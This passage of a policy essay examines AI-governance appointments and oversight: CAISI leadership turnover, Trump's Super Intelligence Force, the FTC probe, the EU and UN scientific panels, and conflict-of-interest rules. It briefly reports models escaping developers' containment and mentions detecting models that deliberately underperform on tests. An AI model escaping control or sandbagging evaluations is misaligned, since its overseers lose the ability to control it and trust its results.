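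During Fall's time at the centre, its tests seem to have mattered to a major decision. In June Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models because of their hacking abilities, then lifted them about two weeks later. Anthropic said that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed "that they are extraordinarily strong" (Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*). This is the company's account, and the centre's own report would have been better evidence. Fall had little public role. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that he was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit.

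Fall resigned on 20 July, about three months after he started. Neither he nor the department gave a reason. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). The department had not said so in April, when its spokesman introduced Fall as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership.

Arvind Raman has been acting director since then. He is also the director of NIST, a job he began on 30 June after serving as dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026). The department expected to name a permanent head of the centre "in the coming weeks", but had not done so by 8 November, when ABC News carried an Associated Press investigation of the centre. The 210-day limit on acting officials doesn't apply to this job, so Raman could hold both posts indefinitely.

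Christiano, whose arrival had supposedly caused a revolt, outlasted Kelly, Burns and Fall. On his website, he calls himself a technical advisor to the centre and its former technical lead. The OpenAI Foundation, which added him to its board in September 2026, calls him a "Senior Tech Advisor" to the centre. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) refers to his federal role in the past tense, but he seems to have kept it, because the foundation has explained how he will avoid conflicts between the two positions. He will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Evaluating models is the centre's main job and was the reason Raimondo hired him, so his advice must now be about other things, such as research methods.

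### Control over publication and reporting lines

A president can influence a testing office without changing its director, by deciding what it may publish and whom its staff report to.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave part of the government's AI testing to other agencies. It told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. These agencies would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models.

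Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He addressed it to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and sent a copy to Lutnick, whose department houses the centre. Budd's argument was mostly about competition with China. The centre's published tests had found serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and he wrote that American businesses could use this research to avoid unsafe products. He supported the NSA's new role and asked only that the centre be free to publish "to the extent possible".

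In his letter, Budd refers to the instruction as something he had read about in the press, and its exact terms are not public. There is better evidence that the centre then stopped publishing reports. Members of Congress asked in August why it had stopped, and ABC News reported in November that it was still not publishing its research.

Secrecy makes sense for some of this work, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help others repeat the attack. It is harder to justify for general conclusions, such as whether a developer's safeguards worked. Publication also made appointments less important, because outside researchers who distrusted an appointee, whether an effective altruist or a former Anthropic employee, could check the centre's methods and results for bias. Without publication, they have to trust whoever is in charge.

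By the autumn it was becoming unclear who was in charge of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised an article in The Information, a technology news site, about a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier, at about the time Burns arrived and left. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

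The Associated Press reported a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Both stories could be about the same arrangement. All four sources were anonymous, but two were serving officials, one of whom defended the change, and two had left government. It is unlikely that all four were wrong in saying that the White House had taken a more direct role.

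Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has produced an example, but an altered finding would be very hard to spot while the centre publishes nothing.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Four officials lead it:

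| Leader | Government post | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Corporate lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, US attorney in Manhattan |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Senate lawyer, solicitor general of Virginia |
| Emil Michael | Head of research and technology at the Pentagon | Senior executive at Uber |
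| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Managing partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz |

Clayton is in charge and also has the informal title of "AI czar", according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026). His Senate confirmation hearing was in mid-July, so he had been intelligence director for less than three months.

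The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, writes that it has no statutory authority and no budget. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. It can't give orders to companies, but each of its leaders has considerable power in his own post. For example, Ferguson's agency can take companies to court, and Michael helps to decide which technologies the Pentagon develops.

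All four leaders of the task force have law degrees. None has a background in AI research, catastrophic-risk research or civil-rights work. Michael and Kupor have business experience in the technology industry, and Kupor's role as a personnel director may be useful if agencies need to hire engineers quickly. The task force is probably exempt from the fair-balance requirement because its members are federal employees.

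The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, listed the three areas that the president's science council will cover in its report on AI risks:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
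- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning ones with both peaceful and harmful uses
- control of models and accountability for them

Most of that list matches the concerns of catastrophic-risk researchers, who have no seat among the leaders. A group can therefore get its concerns onto the agenda without a seat. National-security officials share many of these concerns, and Clayton and Michael both hold national-security posts. Civil-rights experts had no comparable ally among the leaders, and the list does not mention discrimination, privacy or jobs. The task force is supposed to deal with public-interest groups, so it may still hear from people who work on those subjects, but it has not asked its scientific advisers to study them.

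### The FTC investigation

Ferguson is also investigating two of the companies the task force is supposed to work with. On 30 September, the day after technology executives signed Trump's voluntary safety accord, the FTC confirmed to CBS News and ABC News that it was looking into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Ruberry (2026) noted the timing in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, but the agency had opened the investigation in the summer, according to the CBS report as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

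The FTC is investigating whether the companies broke the law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Stan links the investigation to AI agents that escaped from their testing environments. The CBS and ABC reports didn't describe any specific conduct.

The investigation also involves METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and took over an evaluation project that Christiano had started. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) lists it alongside the two companies as a subject of the investigation, whereas CBS reported that the FTC planned to request information from it. METR is probably more a source of evidence than a target, because the FTC's consumer-protection law generally doesn't cover genuine non-profits, though the agency can still demand documents from them. If a company tells customers that outside experts have tested its model, a consumer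 regulator can reasonably ask those experts what they found.

Even so, an FTC demand burdens a small organisation, and METR is one of the few outside groups that test frontier models and publish the results. Because the federal centre is silent, the public depends on such groups more than it did a year ago. An evaluator that expects investigators to read its files may also write less candidly about its findings.

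Ferguson's two roles are an awkward combination, because a company that warned the task force about a dangerous failure would be telling a man who could use the information against it. Since the Slaughter ruling, Trump could also threaten to fire Ferguson to make him drop the investigation of a company Trump liked or pursue one Trump disliked. There is no public evidence that Trump has done either, and the FTC opened the case months before the task force existed.

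### The case for officials who answer to elected leaders

The best argument for the task force is the accountability argument that supporters of the Slaughter ruling make. Voters can punish a president whose AI policy goes wrong, but they cannot punish a NIST scientist or a non-profit evaluator.

Defenders can also point to earlier disagreements within the administration. In June, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI policy, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough, according to Axios. The president or his chief of staff could settle that dispute, but civil servants at NIST couldn't have. Some people told the Associated Press that being close to the president might also help the testing centre by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre's budget is about one-eighth that of its British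 counterpart.

Political selection began before Trump. Biden put a White House aide in charge of the institute, and if VentureBeat's sources were right, his Commerce Secretary personally chose its most controversial employee, Christiano. A Republican could fairly ask why those choices were treated as based on expertise and Clayton's appointment is treated as political. Part of the answer is that Christiano had tested models before and Clayton has not, but Clayton's job is to coordinate policy, and a former head of a large regulator is a plausible choice for that.

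The accountability argument is much weaker for the centre's tests, because testers who report to the White House may soften unwelcome findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". She also wanted them to enact policy, which would give experts more power than the accountability argument justifies, though they have a stronger claim to control the measurements.

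Accountability also requires voters to know what the president knew. If the centre warns the White House about a model and the White House does nothing, voters can't hold anyone responsible unless the warning is public. An agency under political control can still publish its results. A presidential appointee heads the federal road-safety agency, which publishes its crash-test results.

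## How the EU and the UN pick their expert panels

The European Union and the United Nations published criteria for their main AI panels, invited applications and chose members from the people who applied. Trump, by contrast, picked the leaders of his task force without advertising the jobs. Neither panel can make rules, but the EU's can formally warn regulators about a particular model, so AI companies have more reason to care who sits on it.

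### The EU's 2018 expert group

In 2018, the European Commission, the EU's executive, used an open call to recruit a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines. Nearly half of the group's 52 members came from companies and trade associations, including Google, IBM, SAP and Airbus. Its chair was a former president of Nokia.

One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the process in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel when the guidelines came out in April 2019. He accused industry of "ethics washing", or organising ethical debates to delay binding laws, and counted only four ethicists in the group. Metzinger had helped to draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. He wrote that pressure from industry had softened the list and eliminated the phrase "red lines".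 He still thought the guidelines were better than anything available elsewhere.

The guidelines did not prevent legislation, if that was what companies hoped for. In 2024 the EU adopted a binding law, the AI Act, which bans some kinds of social scoring. Metzinger's complaint about the membership is harder to answer, because an open call does little to limit industry's influence if companies can apply, since many of them employ people to take part in such groups.

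### How the Commission chose its scientific panel

The AI Act created a scientific panel to help enforce its rules on general-purpose models, a category that includes frontier AI. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for choosing members. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission sets the exact number after consulting the AI Board, which represents national governments, but selects the members itself.

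At least four-fifths of the EU panel's members must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these 30 countries should have between one and three members, although the Commission can leave a country out if nobody suitable applies or if including it would leave a gap in the panel's expertise. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

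Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The regulation also requires expertise in fundamental rights and equality, but only "as appropriate", so the panel may not include an expert in either.

Applications opened on 16 June 2025 and closed on 14 September, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas:

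- testing what models can do and how they affect people
- methods of assessing risk
- technical safeguards and company safety practices
- misuse, and risks to society from models in use
- cyberattacks carried out with AI
- protecting models from theft and leaks
- dangers that arise from a model's own behaviour, such as deception or loss of control
- measuring the computing power used in training

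The call mentions discrimination and fundamental rights only as examples within the first and fourth areas. A civil-rights lawyer could apply but had to show that her work dealt with AI or its effects. The list still gives reviewers much more guidance than California's undefined term "AI safety experts".

Applicants also had to declare their jobs, consultancies and research funding over the past five years, current investments above a set amount, and any relevant interests of close relatives. The funding questions cover non-profits as well as companies, so a researcher with a grant from Coefficient Giving would probably have to declare it. The Commission publishes the declarations of everyone it appoints. California's SB 1047 had no such disclosure rule for its board.

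On 1 June 2026 the European Commission announced the 60 members of its expert panel. They include 47 EU nationals, an Icelander, a Norwegian and 11 people from other countries, one fewer than the maximum allowed from outside that group. Every EU country has at least one member, and seven have three. The members nominated as chair Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works at Cambridge and helped to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk there.

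Catastrophic-risk researchers are well represented on the panel, though they have no seat among the leaders of Trump's task force. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, and Adam Gleave co-founded the safety research organisation FAR.AI. Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, the evaluator from which the FTC wants information. The rules bar only people with current ties, so Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI, were eligible. The panel also includes scholars of law and ethics, such as the philosopher Judith Simon and the legal scholar Michèle Finck.

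### What the EU panel can do

The panel's strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the legal test for "systemic risk". The law presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

An alert needs votes from a majority of the members, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled. It goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on these models. The office has two weeks to process a complete alert. It can then demand information from the developer, evaluate the model, seek changes to it, or close the case without acting.

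The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from a developer. The member leading a piece of work makes the request, which needs the support of a third of the panel. Twenty members who distrusted a company could therefore ask for its test records even if they didn't have the votes to issue an alert. The AI Office can refuse the request. If it agrees, only the lead member and up to two colleagues can see the documents.

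So far, the panel's influence has come mainly through advice. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that had escaped their developers' control. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked both companies to report every case in which a model had broken containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. In November the panel began planning work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation and social risks, weapons, and loss of control. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alerts.

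These rules protect the panel from AI companies much better than from the Commission. The Commission chooses the panel's members, appoints its chair on their recommendation, provides its secretariat and decides what to do about its warnings. The regulation allows the Commission to dismiss a member for specific reasons, such as a tie to an AI provider or a breach of confidentiality. The call adds a vaguer reason, that the member is "no longer capable of contributing effectively". Even so, panel members probably have more protection from dismissal than members of US federal commissions have had since the Slaughter ruling.

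### Companies, campaigners and the people who draft the details

Companies have seats on a separate body, the Advisory Forum, whose 174 members also come from universities and civil society (Agence Europe, *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*, 2026). The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Uuk reported that the forum elected two co-chairs in November, one for commercial members and one for non-commercial members (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

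SB 1047 would have put industry and independent experts on one board, where they could outvote each other. The EU's arrangement avoids that, but it means the scientific panel has to learn about unreleased models from documents the AI Office obtains or from hearings with outsiders.

The AI Act leaves many details to technical standards and a code of practice, and critics have complained about who writes both. A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, drafts most of the standards. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law, so the drafters have considerable power.

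In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that more than half of the committee's members worked for companies or consultancies. Standards bodies usually reply that experts can take part through their national organisations, that delegations work by consensus, and that a standard has no special legal effect until the Commission accepts it. The Commission's approval is a useful check, but the right to take part is less useful to a small charity than to a large company, which can pay an employee to do work that takes years.

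In 2024, the Commission recruited 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Campaigners, including Corporate Europe Observatory, objected that AI developers had their own workshops with the chairs while other participants had much less access. The Commission had planned these workshops from the start because the code was mainly addressed to developers. That justifies asking developers whether a measure is workable, but the workshops also gave them more opportunity to argue for weaker measures. The developers didn't get everything they wanted, and Meta refused to sign the finished code in July 2025, saying it went beyond the AI Act.

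Four of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs now sit on the scientific panel: Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald. They know the code better than almost anyone, but if it isn't working, they may be reluctant to tell the AI Office.

### How the UN chose its 40 members

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. The panel summarises research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI and publishes a report each year. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

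The resolution required the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to hold an open call and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He had to consider expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution doesn't list any disqualifying conflicts.

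Guterres also had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. This vague phrase followed a dispute over nominations. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

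The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It asked for an application form and a CV of up to three pages, both in English, for an unpaid post. The call was for people who worked on AI itself (including safety and alignment), on its uses in fields such as medicine, or on its social effects, ethics and governance. That is a much wider range than the EU's eight areas.

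More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates. His final list had 19 women and 21 men.

The Assembly held a recorded vote on 12 February 2026 at the request of the United States. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

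The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach and said that the UN shouldn't dictate how countries govern AI. She also criticised "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The charge of overreach exaggerates the panel's power, since its reports can't prescribe policy or bind anyone. Her complaint about transparency has some merit, because the UN lists the selection criteria in its explanation but doesn't say how reviewers scored candidates or how much weight they gave to a government's nomination.

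Ukraine objected to one person, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said that Neznamov's links to Russian institutions, including a senior job at a state-owned bank, raised a possible conflict of interest. The Assembly was voting on the whole list, so Ukraine couldn't vote against him alone. It abstained, and he joined the panel.

In March the members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects the report covers, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. When the report was released, Bengio said that science can't currently guarantee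 that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

### Who sits on the two panels

Bengio is the only person on both panels. This table sorts members by nationality into the UN's five regional groups.

| UN regional group | EU panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 40 | 15 |
| Eastern Europe | 17 | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific | 2 | 10 |
| Africa | 1 | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 | 4 |
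| **Total** | **60** | **40** |

("Others" here includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. The UN puts Cyprus in the Asia-Pacific group, so one of the EU panel's two members from that group is a Cypriot.)

The table also sorts the UN panel by employer, based on the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. It counts people with several jobs once, under what appears to be their main one. The figures for field come from a writer for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, who counted the disciplines, named the less common ones and noted a clear bias towards computer science and engineering.

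| UN panel | Members |
|---|---|
| *By main employer* | |
| University | 28 |
| Company | 7 |
| Public research body or programme | 3 |
| Non-profit or news organisation | 2 |
| *By field* | |
| Mostly computer science and engineering | 32 |
| Physics | 2 |
| Philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine | 1 each |

Most of the EU panel's members also work in universities, and the Commission places the others in public-sector organisations, independent research and civil society.

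Four UN panel members work for large American technology companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The EU's independence rule would have excluded all four. The UN panel can have at most two members of any nationality, but none of the four is American, so they don't count towards the limit for Americans. The two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are academics. Nobody on the UN panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

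### What an open call changes

A president or governor usually chooses from people whom advisers already know or who have lobbied for the job. An open call can reach someone like Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, who heads an AI centre at Makerere University in Uganda and whom few foreign ministers would have considered. But applicants must be able to afford to serve, because the UN doesn't pay its members and the EU pays its experts only for particular tasks. That suits professors with secure salaries and company employees whose bosses approve, and probably deters people from small advocacy groups.

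Officials run most of the process instead of politicians, but they also have discretion. The UN's reviewers cut more than 2,600 candidates to a few dozen in about three months. They didn't question any of the candidates in public, as a US Senate committee can with a nominee. The Commission wrote the call for applications, judged the responses and now receives the panel's advice. Published criteria still help outsiders see whether an appointee is obviously unqualified. An American judge relied on similar criteria in the vaccine committee's charter when he suspended Kennedy's appointees.

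The EU's minimum of one member per country accounts for 29 of the panel's 60 seats, and only Liechtenstein has no member. Because each country is limited to three members, a fourth excellent German candidate would have lost out to someone from a country with fewer specialists. We can't tell how much expertise the panel lost this way without seeing the rejected applications. The loss may be modest, because the quotas are based on nationality, not workplace. The University of Cambridge, which is outside the EU, lists an Irish, an Italian and a Spanish panel member who all belong to its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

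The limit on members from outside the EU and its three partner countries may have kept out more expertise. The Commission filled 11 of the 12 places open to them. At least five went to people known for work on the most severe risks: Bengio, Brundage, Gleave, Hilton and the biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson. That suggests the Commission could not find enough of this expertise among European applicants.

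The quotas are also weaker as a form of representation because they count members by nationality. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion* objects that most of the UN panel's members were educated in North America or Europe and worked mainly in the Global North. The members' biographies partly support this. Four of the eight African members hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. Of the other four, two work at African universities and one runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.

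Unlike the American fair-balance rule, neither set of quotas covers members' opinions, so a panel of 29 nationalities could still consist entirely of people from the same professional circle. The EU panel is more varied than that, but five of its members, including the chair, are current or former members of the same Cambridge centre. ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine-learning researchers, counts ten of its affiliates on the panel. The UN allows at most two people per affiliation, a limit that Princeton and ETH Zurich have already reached.

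National governments in the EU can vouch for a candidate's expertise but cannot block an appointment. The Commission can decline to act on any of the panel's warnings. At the UN, governments could collectively have rejected Guterres's list, but no single government could have blocked it, not even the United States.

Governments also have less control over the UN panel's findings than over those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where they help to set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. UN officials don't review or approve the AI panel's findings. But the Assembly can decide during a review in its 2027–28 session whether to continue the panel's mandate, before the first members' terms end in February 2029. Oweke points out that the resolution left the panel's working procedures undefined. When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain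 urged them to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

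## Industry ties: company seats, recusal and licensed auditors

The EU's scientific panel excludes anyone who works for an AI provider, while the UN's panel includes four employees of technology companies. Excluding people with industry ties can deprive a panel of expertise, and including them can create conflicts of interest, because the people who know frontier models best usually work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies or rely on them for research funding.

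Ethics rules can reduce the resulting conflicts of interest, though each has gaps. Several recent proposals would instead have private auditors inspect models, but those auditors would need AI companies to hire them.

### Conflict-of-interest rules and their weaknesses

Exclusion is the simplest rule, but drafters have to think of every tie that matters, and some of the strongest ties in AI are hard to define in a law. A professor may have no shares or consulting contract but still run experiments on computing power that Google donates and have students who hope to work at Anthropic.

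Under a disclosure rule, experts can serve as long as they declare their ties. This assumes that other people will discount a conflicted expert's advice by roughly the right amount. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had seen it close up. Some of the advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were worse than those of guessers who didn't know. Board members may do better because they can question a colleague for months, but the experiment is still a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

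The main federal rule requires recusal. Section 208 of title 18, a criminal law, bars officials from working on a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer or an organisation they help run. A test of one company's model is clearly a particular matter, while a general debate about AI and the economy is not. A regulation that applies only to frontier developers probably is one, because it affects a small and identifiable group.

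If a board's industry members have to recuse themselves from every rule for frontier developers, they will miss most of the board's important votes. Each recusal can also have the same effect as a vote against. On a nine-member board that needs five votes to pass a standard, two recusals mean that five of the remaining seven members must agree.

If the law lets them take part in general rules, they vote on exactly the decisions that could cost their employers most. Federal ethics regulations already allow this on advisory committees. A part-time member may advise on a matter that affects a whole industry, even if the member's employer belongs to it, as long as the employer isn't affected in some special way. (The exemption doesn't cover shares that the member owns.)

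The White House task force, for example, commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science council. The report's subjects include "model control and accountability", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). An adviser paid by an AI developer could help write that part, because any advice on it would apply to all developers alike.

Officials can also sell the shares that cause the conflict. Full-time officials can defer the capital-gains tax when ethics rules require a sale, but part-time advisers can't, which makes selling expensive for the people most likely to serve on a board. Selling shares doesn't remove conflicts that come from friendships or the hope of going back to the company.

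Ordinary federal rules set a cooling-off period for new officials, who must stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for one year after leaving it, unless an ethics official gives permission. The Commerce Department could have relied on this rule for Collin Burns. A longer period would further weaken loyalty to the old employer, but an engineer who spends two years away from frontier models before joining a board will have missed several generations of them.

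The official who makes an appointment can waive section 208 by deciding that a financial interest is too small to affect the person's work. For members of advisory committees, the official only has to certify that the government's need for them outweighs the conflict. Some waivers are sensible, since a tiny holding shouldn't disqualify the only specialist in a subject, but the official who grants the waiver is usually the one who wanted the appointment.

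### The Homeland Security board of 2024

The Biden administration had the most prominent American AI board with company seats. Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, announced the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024 and chaired it himself. It was to recommend ways of protecting power grids, transport and manufacturing from AI-driven attacks, according to Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang, and more join the federal AI safety board*. It had 22 members:

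| Sector | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, AMD, IBM, Adobe and Cisco | 10 |
| Other companies | Heads of Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and Northrop Grumman | 3 |
| Civil-rights and civil-liberties groups | Maya Wiley, Damon Hewitt and Alexandra Reeve Givens | 3 |
| Researchers | Fei-Fei Li, Nicol Turner Lee and Rumman Chowdhury | 3 |
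| Government | The governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle and the White House science adviser | 3 |

Companies held 13 of the 22 seats, and technology companies held ten of those. Critics, including Timnit Gebru, compared this to letting foxes guard a henhouse. Mayorkas replied that the executives understood the board's mission was not business development. He had chosen to leave out social-media companies, which excluded Meta, then the leading American developer of models that anyone can download.

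The company members had different interests. Airlines buy AI systems and suffer if they fail, so Delta's chief executive had reason to want more from developers than OpenAI's might have offered. The board also gave civil-rights groups three seats, whereas SB 1047's board had none for them. No independent catastrophic-risk researcher was a member. The closest was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had been an AI safety researcher but now ran a company.

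Biden's executive order placed the board under a law that allows the Secretary to exempt committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Opponents challenging the board's balance in court, as doctors later did with the vaccine committee, would have had a much weaker case.

In November 2024 the department published a framework, written with the board, that set out voluntary responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. Developers' responsibilities included testing their models for dangerous capabilities. The board had no power to bind anyone, so its guidance would have been voluntary even if civil-rights lawyers had filled every seat. The framework's voluntary status therefore doesn't prove that the executives on the board protected themselves. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the department's acting secretary ended all appointments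 to its advisory committees. The board had lasted about nine months, which is too short to show whether its membership made much difference.

### Whether companies should have seats

The best argument for company seats is that employees of AI developers know things nobody else does. Developers use their models internally for months before releasing them, for instance to write code and run experiments. An outsider drafting a rule about testing "before release" may not realise how much could go wrong in those months, while a company employee would notice at once. An employee can also tell the board which tests are cheap to run, which ones engineers could game and which would delay a release by six months.

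Supporters of company seats can add that a company's interests are easy to see. OpenAI's chief executive has an obvious stake in how AI is regulated, whereas a consultant or professor may have ties that are much harder to detect. Companies without seats will still lobby officials, but in private, where board members can't respond.

Opponents can accept nearly all of this and still argue that companies don't need a vote. A board can require documents, question a company's engineers as witnesses and hire former employees who have sold their shares. The EU's scientific panel works roughly like this. The panel has to know which documents to ask for, but its former OpenAI employees can probably help with that.

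Recusal also fails to prevent two harms. Rival developers share an interest in avoiding rules that would cost all of them money, and a member who recuses herself only from decisions about her own company can still defend that interest in every other discussion. She could also see confidential information about competitors, including what their unreleased models can do.

Older regulators have compromised by giving industry a limited role. Advisory committees at the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, include industry representatives who can speak but not vote. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, has five members, and by law exactly two must be current or former certified accountants. Either design would suit frontier AI, but non-voting seats seem better for a board that sets binding rules, because they provide most of the information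 without giving companies a share of the decision. Warner's Risk Board would only have advised, so company votes would have mattered less, but his bill should still have limited the number of company votes.

### Paul Christiano's two positions

Christiano is the clearest example of the drawbacks of recusal. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and is a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, the company itself. He is also a member of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI and can stop the release of a model. As an adviser to the federal testing centre, he is recusing himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

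The foundation holds a large stake in OpenAI Group, and section 208 treats an organisation's financial interests as those of its directors. OpenAI might gain customers if the centre found a rival's model unsafe, so a recusal covering only OpenAI's own models would not have been enough.

He can still do some useful work for the government, such as inventing a way to detect a model that deliberately underperforms on a test, as long as somebody else applies it to real models and interprets the results. He could also explain published research to the centre's staff. It's less clear whether he should advise on which dangers every developer should have to test for. That advice isn't an evaluation, but it would affect OpenAI as much as any other developer, so a cautious ethics lawyer would probably tell him to stay out of it.

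This leaves out the testing that made him valuable, and it is harder to learn from a textbook how to judge whether a result is alarming than to learn a method. A large board can manage when a member is recused, but a small testing office that loses one of the country's most experienced testers may have nobody as good to replace him.

One reasonable defence of his choice is that he may be able to prevent more harm at OpenAI than he could in government, because the committee he has joined can block a release, while the testing centre can't order a company to do anything. OpenAI gets most of that benefit, though. The public keeps an adviser who can't comment on any particular model, and despite his recusal he still knows about the centre's unpublished methods. Confidentiality rules forbid him to share that knowledge, but outsiders can't check whether he complies.

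### Licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act

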